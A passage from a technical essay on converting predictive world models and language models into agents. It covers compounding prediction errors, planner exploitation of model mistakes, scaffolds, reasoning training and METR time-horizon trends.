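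*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a related failure in which the predictor is wrong about its own future skill. In the paper's card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Playing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best strategy. Playing a heart on the first turn wins half the time, whatever comes later, and any other sequence loses.

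Suppose the training data come from players who choose at random. A quarter of those who start with a diamond win, and half of those who start with a heart do. Two-thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, so a predictor conditioned on winning will output "heart" as the first move two times out of three. These odds reflect the losing moves that random players often make after starting with a diamond, although the predictor itself would always play the remaining diamonds.

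This agent wins two games in three, compared with three in eight for the random players. The developer can then retrain the predictor on the games the agent won. Each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5, and the agent's win rate rises from 67% to 75%, 83% and 90%. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this retraining converges to the best strategy for a broad class of games, provided the original predictor gives every action some chance.

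The experiments used very small networks. One learned from all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses. It scored an average of 0.57 points per game (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw) when it went first against a random opponent. Asking it for winning moves raised the score to 0.71, and two rounds of retraining raised it to 0.83.

In another experiment, the network had to open a padlock with 15 switches after watching experts who knew the code. Part of the code changed every time. Retraining cut a measure of the network's false confidence about whether the lock was open from 1.39 to 0.18, but the network still lacked the code, and its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

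Asking a predictor for success gives some improvement with almost no extra work, but further improvement requires the system to act and somebody to record the results. A program that plays noughts and crosses can do this in minutes. Post-training does something similar for language models, and a computer can easily check their attempts at mathematics or programming. A robot has to try things in the real world, or in a model that is good enough to replace it.

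### What conversion costs in 2026

Adding an action input now takes little extra training for models that already predict video well. In *Most of the Way There*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) froze all 33 billion parameters of a video generator and trained about 114 million new ones, 0.34% of the total. The training used 65 hours of video from two kinds of robot and 32 graphics processors. They scored the model by comparing its predicted videos with recordings of real robots carrying out the same commands.

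| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original generator | 24.5 |
| After training on robot video without actions | 38.7 |
| With an action input | 52.7 |
| With training concentrated on motion and layout | 61.2 |
| With the end of each clip carried into the next | 63.3 |

On the benchmark's official test, the finished system used 65 hours of robot data and came first in four of five categories, ahead of systems that had used hundreds or thousands of hours. But its scores were about 16 points lower on long tasks than on short ones, and Wang and colleagues tested only its predictions and did not use it to plan.

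More passive video cannot always replace action data. *DreamDojo* (2026) describes a robot model built from an existing video generator. Further training on videos of people, without any actions, helped only slightly. It helped much more when the developers added "latent actions", which a network infers from the change between one frame and the next. *RynnWorld-Latent* (2026) uses such inferred actions as a shared representation for robots with different bodies. *Learning Transferable Dynamics Priors from Action to World Modeling* (2026) likewise found that large-scale training on real robot actions gave a better starting point for new tasks than training on video with text descriptions. These results are consistent with the success of the 65-hour conversion if the original generator had already learned most of what can be learned from passive video.

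Turning a predictor into a working agent takes considerably more. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the V-JEPA 2 planner from an overlapping team at Meta. Its largest predictor has 8 billion parameters, about 27 times as many as V-JEPA 2's, and was trained on 6,692 hours of robot actions, over 100 times as many. The new planner needs only one photograph as its goal, showing the final result. On a real arm, it grasped objects in 67% of attempts, lifted them in 50%, and picked them up and placed them in 27%. V-JEPA 2 succeeded at pick-and-place in 65% to 80% of attempts when given three photographs. The two tests used different setups, but the drop suggests that the extra photographs had supplied a large part of the plan.

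Computing power is not the main obstacle. The largest training run took 9.5 × 10²² operations, which 256 chips would finish in about 11 days at 400 trillion operations per second each, a realistic speed for recent hardware. In simulated kitchens, models could move the arm to a target after about 10²⁰ operations of training and get around an obstacle after 10²¹ to 10²². None could push an object towards a target until about 10²², which the same 256 chips would reach in just over a day. Zholus and colleagues also estimate that the prediction error is approaching a floor with their current data and training method, so longer training may not help much. Planning takes several seconds per decision on a cluster of processors, which is tolerable for a slow arm but too slow for catching a falling glass.

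How a predictor represents a scene can matter as much as how large the predictor is. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) describes a planner whose model represents a scene as separate objects instead of a grid of image patches. It succeeded on 86.1% of a set of simulated robot tasks, compared with 35.2% for a planner built on V-JEPA 2.1, the same video network that RoboJEPA uses. The new planner placed objects correctly in 76.7% of attempts, while the older one never did. Part of the overall gain came from a better action-conditioned predictor, which raised success to 58.3% even with the old patches. Some of the knowledge that seemed to be missing was therefore present in a form the planner could not use, which is evidence for an overhang. But it took new research to discover this and more training to benefit from it.

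Some developers now skip the separate planner. *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026) uses video without action labels to train the part of a network that will later choose actions, then adjusts that part with labelled demonstrations. If this works well in general, there may never be a period when a finished predictor exists without a planner.

Objectives and memory have improved least. To make a goal photograph for RoboJEPA, the researchers moved the robot through a set motion and put the object in its gripper by hand, so somebody had to stage the result before the robot could pursue it. That works in a laboratory, but nobody can photograph a repaired engine before repairing it. RoboJEPA's predictor looks back at most eight time steps. The V-JEPA 2 paper leaves goals stated in words to future work, and the Dreamer 4 paper does the same with long-term memory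 and language understanding. Training on 65 hours of robot video does not provide any of these abilities.

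## How prediction errors limit the length of plans

AlphaGo Zero could simulate twenty moves ahead without error because its simulator followed the exact rules of Go. A learned model makes a small error at every step, and these errors accumulate over a long plan.

### Survival over many steps

Suppose each step of a plan has a chance e of a fatal error, one that ruins the whole plan, and errors at different steps are independent. A plan of H steps then survives with probability

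(1 − e)^H

At 1% error, half of plans survive 69 steps. At 0.1%, half survive 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the longest plan that meets a required success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

Plans must be much shorter if they have to succeed more reliably. If 99% of plans have to succeed, a model with a 1% error rate per step can plan one step ahead, and a model with a 0.1% error rate can plan ten.

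Many errors are not fatal at once. A model may place a robot's gripper a millimetre from its true position and then predict the next step from there. If each step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies the existing error by at most L, the error after K steps is at most

ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1))

as *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) proves in a few lines. With 1 mm of new error per step, the limit after 20 steps is 20 mm if L is 1, 187 mm if L is 1.2, and only 5 mm if L is 0.8. A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl is a case of small L, because it ends up in the same place wherever it starts. A pencil balanced on its tip is the opposite. Two tasks with the same one-step accuracy can therefore allow plans of very different lengths.

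### Why planners find a model's mistakes

Planners favour plans that the model overrates, even when the model's errors are purely random. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest estimate will look about 3.2 units better than it is. This gap is about 1.5 units with ten plans and 4.9 with a million.

Search can still be worthwhile. If the plans' true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 1, the plan that looks best out of 1,000 appears to be 4.6 units better than average and is actually 2.3 units better.

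The bigger problem is that models make larger errors in unfamiliar situations. Suppose ten of the 1,000 equally good plans lead to situations absent from the training data, where the standard deviation of the error is 5. One of those ten will have the highest predicted score about 95% of the time.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes this effect in planners that repeatedly adjust a sequence of actions to improve its predicted result. The adjustments push the model into situations that were rare in its training data, where its errors are large and accumulate. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) compares the resulting plans to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a classifier confidently mislabels them. The rate of such plans was 52%, 16% and 7% in three test settings. Keeping the actions within limits lowered the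 first rate to 37% and the third to 1%, but the second stayed at 16%.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) mentions a similar problem in economics. According to the Lucas critique, a policy that looks good in a model of the economy can fail because people change their behaviour in response to it, just as the forecast for the tunnel would be wrong if fifty thousand drivers acted on it.

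### Better-looking predictions and better actions

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested image and video generators inside a control loop. An existing agent proposes several plans, the world model generates what the agent would see under each, and a scoring step picks one. The agent then acts, observes the result and plans again. In the results below, the agent was a vision-language model.

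| Simulated task | Agent alone | With the best world model |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a partly hidden object | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Find the spot shown in a photograph | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Explore a building and answer questions (score) | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| Robot-arm tasks | 44.5% | 46.5% |

On robot-arm tasks, adding a world model gave the stronger agent four more successes in 200 attempts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contact between objects is much harder to predict than a change of view. A weaker agent's success rate on the same tasks rose much more, from 24% to 44.7%, about the rate the stronger agent achieved without a world model.

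Success depended more on whether the video showed the result of the agent's proposed action than on visual quality, which did not reliably help. On the hidden-object task, a generator with 1.5 billion parameters reached a 61.0% success rate after training on action data, while one with 14 billion parameters reached 58.3% without it. Increasing the average number of simulated futures per attempt from 3 to 11 raised the smaller generator's success rate from 53.4% to 61.0%.

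*WorldArena* (2026) is a benchmark that scores both the quality of a model's video and its usefulness for planning. *Motubrain* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.36 between the two, so differences in video quality account for about 13% of the variation in planning success. The Motubrain model still did well at both, with the top video score among the models compared and success in 95.8% of attempts at 50 simulated robot tasks.

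Lower numerical error also does not guarantee better planning. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, compared three versions of a small world model in a simulated pair of rooms joined by a door. Their one-step errors differed by up to a factor of seven. When the goal was 25 frames away, the more accurate versions reached it more often. When it was 100 frames away, the two most accurate versions ended up farther from it than an agent that moved at random, and the least accurate version planned best. The study used one toy environment and trained each version only once, so it is weak evidence on its own.

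Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, found a likely reason for such results by replacing the learned model with a perfect one, the simulator itself. Their planner looked five steps ahead and chose the actions that brought a simulated robot closest to a target. With perfect predictions, success fell from 92% to 41% when the target was twenty steps away instead of five. The learned model scored 40% at twenty steps, so better predictions could hardly have helped. Scoring short plans by distance penalises moves away from the target, which a robot often has to make first, for example to get its gripper into position. Making the predictor 81 times larger improved its predictions but did not let the system plan further ahead.

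### Sudden collapse in language agents

An agent can also be wrong about the present. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, tested how much changing information a language agent can keep track of. They built three simulated environments, in which the agent moves objects between rooms and containers, finds its way past locked doors, or runs software tools that depend on one another's outputs. At each step, one call to the language model chooses an action, a second updates the agent's written record of the world, and a third checks the action but cannot stop it. The simulator keeps the true state so that the agent's record can be compared with it.

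Song and Cai varied the number of items the agent has to track (state size: 5, 10, 20 or 40) and the number of conditions an action depends on (state dependency: 1, 2, 4 or 6). They ran each of the 16 combinations 100 times, with a limit of 40 steps. In the object-moving puzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with 5 items, did worse with 10 as the dependency increased, and never succeeded with 20 or 40. In a finer scan at the lowest dependency, its success collapsed at about 14 items, compared with about 10 for Llama 3 70B, 16 for GPT-4o and 19 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini therefore collapsed later than the larger GPT-4o, although Song and Cai write that stronger models collapse later.

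Among collapsed runs near the boundary, the agent's record of the state became unreliable before its first invalid action in 71% to 78% of cases, depending on the environment and model, and at the same step in nearly all the others. The median lead was two steps. For Claude Haiku 4.5 in the puzzle, agreement between the record and the true state fell from 84% three steps before the first invalid action to 39% at that action. A better planner would not have prevented these failures, because it would have planned from the wrong starting point.

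The suddenness of the drop is weaker evidence. Song and Cai chose the puzzle for their main experiment partly because a pilot had shown a drop of at least 20 percentage points between neighbouring settings. The survival formula also produces steep drops without a special boundary. Over 40 steps, raising the per-step error rate from 0.5% to 5% cuts success from 82% to 13%.

### What the remedies cost

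Replanning after each step replaces the predicted state with a real observation, so prediction errors have less time to accumulate. But the planner has to run at every step, and replanning cannot undo an action like dropping a glass. Alrasheed and colleagues measured the benefit of replanning on sixteen simulated robot tasks, using a predictor built on V-JEPA 2.1.

| Steps imagined | Replans from real observations | Success |
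|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 23% |
| 5 | Yes | 30% |
| 30, with six times the computation | No | 36% |
| 30, with the same computation as 5 | Yes | 47% |
| 30, with six times the computation | Yes | 52% |
| 5, towards subgoals five steps away | Yes | 76% |

Replanning helped more when the imagined plan was long enough to reach the goal. Nearby subgoals helped most, but they came from an expert's recording of the same task, which a robot facing a new task would not have.

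An uncertainty penalty makes it harder for the planner to exploit the predictor's mistakes. Developers train several models and lower a plan's score where their predictions differ, since a difference suggests that the plan has reached situations unlike those in the training data. A method called MOReL goes further and ends a simulated plan, with a penalty, at any highly uncertain step. Training and running five models takes roughly five times as much compute as one. The penalty also rules out good but unfamiliar plans, and it doesn't catch mistakes that all the models share.

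Prediction errors have few steps in which to grow if the plan is short and a value estimate V covers the rest of the task. But V then has to account for everything after the plan ends, including detours that a simple distance score penalises. Training V requires data on how whole tasks turn out. The planner also exploits errors in V, as it did with MR.Q.

Another approach is to have a trained policy propose the actions. When Alrasheed's team had a robot policy generate eight action sequences and used the world model to choose among them, the success rate rose from 65% to 77%. On tasks with new objects or movements, the success rate stayed near zero with or without the world model.

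### A small gain near the threshold

On a 100-step task, a model with a 5% error rate per step succeeds 0.6% of the time, and few customers would pay for that. The success rate rises to 37% at 1% error and 90% at 0.1% error. A cheap planner could therefore go unused for years and then become valuable as the error rate falls.

One percentage point of accuracy is worth much more near the top of the scale:

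| Accuracy per step | Steps that half of plans survive |
|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 1.0 to 1.03 |
| 90% to 91% | 6.6 to 7.3 |
| 98% to 99% | 34 to 69 |

The change can still be gradual over time. To go from 10% to 90% success on a task of any fixed length, a model has to cut its error rate by a factor of about 22, which means halving it about four and a half times. If the error rate halves every seven months, in line with METR's doubling time for task length, this takes about two and a half years. A sudden change would require something that cuts the error rate by a large factor at once.

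Training models to reason before answering may have done that on one narrow task. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words with a number for each, then asked for the sum of the numbers for a given sequence of words. The task supplies both the knowledge and the plan, so the model only has to carry out the plan. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps when answering directly, while R1, its reasoning version, completed over 100. At 80% success, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. Under the survival formula, these results imply about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude 4 Sonnet, a difference that a short test would hardly reveal.

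### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

These calculations assume a constant error rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same assumption to METR's measurements of agents on 170 tasks, most of them technical, but measured task length in the minutes a person would need instead of in steps. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This model fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter. The fit suggested that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents rarely recover from failing one.

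A constant failure rate fit the results less well when the required success rate was higher. It predicts that the task length for 80% success should be about a third of the length for 50%, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found it to be a quarter to a sixth. People also did better on long tasks than a constant rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies 6% at twelve hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time.

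In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted the curve

P(success) = exp(−(t / c)^k)

where t is the task length and c sets the scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time, the difference is large:

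| | Constant rate (k = 1) | Falling rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% success | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Longest task at 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Success on an eight-hour task | 0.4% | 9% |

METR's curve fits slightly better still and gives a 99% horizon twenty times longer than the falling-rate curve. Ord concluded that nobody knows the length of task that agents can complete with 99% reliability.

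The failure rate can also appear to fall with task length when it is constant within each task, as Ord noted in a footnote in 2025. Suppose half of tasks have a 5% chance of failure per minute and the other half 0.5%. An agent then completes 39% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, it would complete 15% of two-hour tasks, but it completes 28%, because nearly all its successes are on the easier kind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve with k below 1 is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or even rise within each task.

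Zhao also tested whether the same steps become harder inside a longer task. Qwen3-8B worked through a chain of simple sums, each using the previous answer. It got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain had 48 steps. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop with chains of 48 and 96 steps. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao supplied the correct answer to step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, errors returned to the level of a short task, so splitting long tasks at checked points can help. Sinha and colleagues found that inserting wrong answers into a model's earlier output also raised its error rate, though not in the reasoning models they tested.

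How much longer plans would get with better predictions depends on whether the failure rate rises or falls during a task. Halving the failure rate at every moment multiplies the workable length by 2^(1/k), where k now describes how the rate changes within each task. That is a factor of 3.2 if k is 0.6 (a falling rate), 2 if k is 1 (a constant rate), and 1.4 if k is 2 (a rising rate). Zhao's result means that we cannot distinguish these cases using success rates on tasks of different lengths.

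## What happened when language models were made into agents

Language models are the largest test so far of what happens when developers turn a strong predictor into an agent. GPT-4 could pass a simulated bar exam in early 2023, but METR later put its time horizon, measured by how long tasks take a skilled person, at about five minutes. By November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a skilled person about a working week. Over that period, developers wrote scaffolds, trained models to reason, and gave them tools such as a command line and a web browser. They also kept building better predictors, so the overall trend has several causes. Experiments that kept the predictor fixed give a clearer measure of how much the other changes contributed.

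### AutoGPT

AutoGPT appeared at the end of March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4. A user typed in a goal, and the program prompted GPT-4 for the next step, carried out that step, such as a web search, saved the result and prompted GPT-4 again. BabyAGI, a similar program, kept a list of tasks that the model updated as it went. Both programs were free, so adding these features to GPT-4 cost almost nothing. *The Agency Overhang* took such programs as a sign that language models had a lot of latent planning ability.

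Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues tested this later in 2023 with *GAIA*, a set of questions that require browsing, reading files and combining several facts. On the easiest questions, GPT-4 alone scored 9.1% and AutoGPT running on GPT-4 scored 14.4%. On the middle level, GPT-4 alone scored 2.6% and AutoGPT scored 0.4%. Neither answered any of the hardest questions correctly. People got 92% right overall. GPT-4 did better when a person chose suitable plugins for each question, scoring 30.3% on the easiest level and 9.7% on the middle one. The tools were useful, but GPT-4 was bad at deciding how to use them.

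AutoGPT often got stuck in loops. A reader who had tried it commented under *The Agency Overhang* that small refinements and a model that could take in about 32,000 tokens would fix this. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, could take in 128,000 tokens, but METR measured its time horizon at about nine minutes. The limit on input length was evidently not the main problem. A scaffold lets a model take more steps, but errors still accumulate with each step.

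### What an enhancement is worth in training compute

Other additions did better. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared them by asking how much extra training each one could replace. They called this the compute-equivalent gain and defined it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C.
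2. Add the enhancement and measure the new performance p*.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Toolformer, for example, was a model with 6.7 billion parameters and access to a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On tests of facts, arithmetic and dates it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. Its compute-equivalent gain on those tests was therefore more than 20.

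| Enhancement | Test | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Facts, arithmetic, dates | Over 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT (uses a browser) | Answering questions | Over 13 | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step when asked | Many benchmarks | Over 9 | None | 10 times |
| Second model picks the best of 100 answers | Mathematics | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
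| LATS, a scaffolded agent | Short programming tasks | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |
| InstructGPT (training on human feedback) | Following instructions | Over 3,900 | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year. At that rate, a gain of 5 equals about one year of growth, and a gain of 20 about two. InstructGPT's gain equals more than five years, which makes it a discontinuity. The extra training used under 1% of the original run's compute, which shows that a predictor can have a lot of unused ability. But the gain was in following instructions, and on many other language tests InstructGPT did no better than the original model.

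The main caveat to all these numbers is that the gains are narrow. A calculator helps a model with arithmetic, whereas more training compute usually improves it at almost everything. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and mostly derived lower bounds from other people's results. They also noted that many enhancements work only on sufficiently large models, and that nobody knew how large the combined gains would be. The AutoGPT results suggest that the combined gains on long tasks were fairly small in 2023.

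### Training a model to reason

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, ran one of the clearest before-and-after experiments in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained only to predict text, and applied reinforcement learning without first showing it any worked examples of reasoning. The result was DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and a program checked them. Each answer then received a score of

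(r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

where r is the reward, here 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 4 of the 16 are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so correct answers score +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely. Over many rounds the model learned to write much longer solutions in which it checked its work and tried other methods.

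On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems for American high-school students, training raised the model's accuracy from 15.6% to 77.9% (71.0% in the first version of the paper). When the trained model answered each problem many times and gave its most common answer, accuracy reached 86.7%. The training took 512 graphics processors a little over eight days, less than 4% of the computing time that DeepSeek had spent on the original model.

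DeepSeek had also made an ordinary chat model from the same predictor, without this training, and it scored 39.2%. Part of the gain from 15.6% therefore came from getting the model to answer the question, since a model that has only learned to continue text may continue the text instead of answering.

The effect on agents was also much smaller than on mathematics. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason this way, in September 2024. METR measured its time horizon at about 22 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary model that Anthropic had released three months earlier, had reached about 18 minutes.

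### Whether training draws out ability or creates it

An overhang exists only if the predictor already has the ability. The scoring rule above gives some reason to think that reinforcement learning depends on the ability already being there. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will produce at least one correct answer in 15% of groups of 16, compared with 0.16% for a model that solves it once in ten thousand attempts.

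Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after this kind of training, first with one attempt per problem and then with up to 1,024. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

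Suppose the original model has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems, while the trained model has a 60% chance on seven of them and no chance on the other three. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 42% of the problems on average and the original model solves 2%. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model solves 99% and the trained model 70%.

Yue's team found this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. In one comparison on 30 competition problems, the original model solved four that the trained model never solved in 1,024 attempts, and the trained model solved none that the original missed. The training seemed to make the model more reliable at what it could already do, but the model lost some of its rarer solutions. Training on a stronger model's written reasoning, by contrast, did enable the model to solve problems that the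 original could not.

One objection is that a model given many attempts can guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted a solution only if its reasoning was also correct, and the trained model then stayed ahead however many attempts both models had. But Yue's team had checked some of the reasoning by hand, and they also saw the reversal in programming, where guesses hardly ever pass the tests.

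Another reply is that the training had been too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. The trained model reliably solved some logic puzzles that the original model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest on the tasks where the original model had been weakest.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give a formula that makes sense of both results. If training rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, the ideal outcome gives an answer y the probability

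q(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

Here p₀ is the original model's probability, R is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Li and Liu call this a free-energy view because the formula resembles one that physicists use for energy and temperature. Suppose the correct answer starts at a probability of 0.1% and earns a reward of 1, while all other answers earn 0. With β at 0.2 its probability rises to 13%, and with β at 0.1 it rises to 96%. A modest change in training can therefore make a rare behaviour the usual one, which would look sudden from outside. An answer that starts at one in a billion would still appear only about once in 45,000 attempts with β at 0.1.

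Li and Liu call the behaviours that a model can produce within a realistic budget its "accessible support". Training draws out an ability when it makes some of these behaviours more frequent, and creates one when it adds new behaviours to the set. They distinguish four cases, in which a behaviour is already common, like following a format; is rare but can be found with enough samples; requires a series of unlikely steps, so that ordinary sampling almost never produces it; or is out of reach altogether. In the last two cases, developers have to add something new, through search, tools, interaction with an environment or data from a better model.

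The paper makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure any model's accessible support. What counts as accessible also depends on the computing budget, since a large laboratory can reach a solution that turns up once in 100,000 attempts and a student can't. Still, the paper's account fits the evidence better than either extreme. Short training on mathematics mostly drew on an overhang, so it could work within days. Longer training went beyond the overhang, but it had to find its solutions first, which takes computing power and time. An agent that learns by running software or searching the web is probably closer to the case of longer training.

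### Whether training can replace a scaffold

Three studies from 2026 looked at scaffolds again, with very different results. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested agents on past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, with 24 hours for each. By far the largest improvement measured came from letting a model read files and run commands itself, instead of only writing code for another program to run. Once a model could do this, elaborate scaffolds added no significant improvement. With the open-weight model GLM 5.2, one long session with a few simple tools won medals in 62.5% of competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best of the published scaffolds tested.

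Using several agents didn't help either. On a smaller set of competitions, a single session won medals in 55.7%, three independent sessions in 52.4%, and three sessions that could message one another in only 33.3%. Judging by the run records, the scaffolds had probably become redundant because the model tried different methods, went back to promising ones and reused its earlier code without an outer program telling it to. The main drawback of running the model without a scaffold was cost. A run cost about $12 in model use, compared with $2 for one of the scaffolds, because the model reread its growing history at every turn. With the smaller model Gemma 4, an older scaffold still did slightly better, though the difference could be chance.

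In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) asked whether a model can learn to do what its scaffold does. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, solve competition mathematics problems in a tree of 85 calls, where some calls proposed solutions and others combined them. Accuracy was 43.6%, compared with about 31% for a single call. They then trained the same model on transcripts of this process to write out the whole process in one go. Its accuracy levelled off at around 36%. A larger model, with 4 billion parameters, closed the gap.

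Gai and colleagues also prove that such a gap must exist for some problems. One example is working out from a metro map whether a passenger can travel between two stations with any number of changes. A scaffold can solve this by repeatedly asking the model whether two stations have a direct connection and keeping a list of the stations reached so far. For 100 stations, it needs at most 10,000 very easy questions. Without the scaffold, the model has to find the answer in one pass through a fixed number of layers. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no model of fixed depth and reasonable size can do this for every map, even with short written reasoning. The proof doesn't cover long written reasoning. In a separate experiment with 20-step sums, a small model that wrote out at least 19 of the steps matched its scaffold.

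In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds to help weaker ones answer questions about what the characters in a story know or believe. The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91 without any training. The gain came mainly from code that took over work the model did unreliably, such as keeping track of who had seen what. On one of the four tests, the stronger models found that fixed rules were enough to get the answers. Some of the new ability therefore came from the stronger model, through the scaffold it wrote.

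These results are compatible because a scaffold helps when the model cannot keep track of a long process itself. Larger models that write long chains of reasoning and have been trained to use tools can do more of this alone. Brilliantov and colleagues saw such a change between two versions of DeepSeek V4, with the finished version gaining more from direct access to files and commands than the preview had. *The Agency Overhang* correctly suggested in 2023 that training a model to work inside a scaffold, which nobody seemed to have done, might help a lot. By 2026, adding an elaborate scaffold to a leading model improved results little on tasks like these, because training had already provided most of the gain.

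### The length of tasks that agents can complete

METR's time horizons are the field's longest series of agent measurements. The early values below come from its original paper and the later ones from its updated task set, so small differences between them mean little.

| Model | Release | Time horizon (50% success) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 minutes |
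| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

The doubling time has shortened. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 110 days now. That is roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with threefold at the 210-day rate. *METR Time Horizons* links the faster pace to rapidly growing spending on reinforcement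 learning. It expected progress to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizeable share of all computing power, but METR's latest figure shows no slowdown yet.

Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that a big increase in reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour time horizons by August 2025. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours, and Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before but without any very large jumps.

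The best candidate for a jump since then is the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which multiplied the horizon by 2.4 in two and a half months. At the 2025 rate, that would have taken five and a half months. The estimate is very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon. The lower end would mean hardly any progress. The upper end would be a 13-fold increase, or about 17 months of progress at the 2025 rate and 26 months at the historical rate, which is still less than several years of progress at once.

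Measurements of long tasks are generally weak. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May that values above 16 hours are unreliable with that task set, which METR later extended. The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in those times could still shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

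The same proportional increase in time horizon may require different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. If so, models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, and progress has accelerated since then by more than the doubling times suggest.

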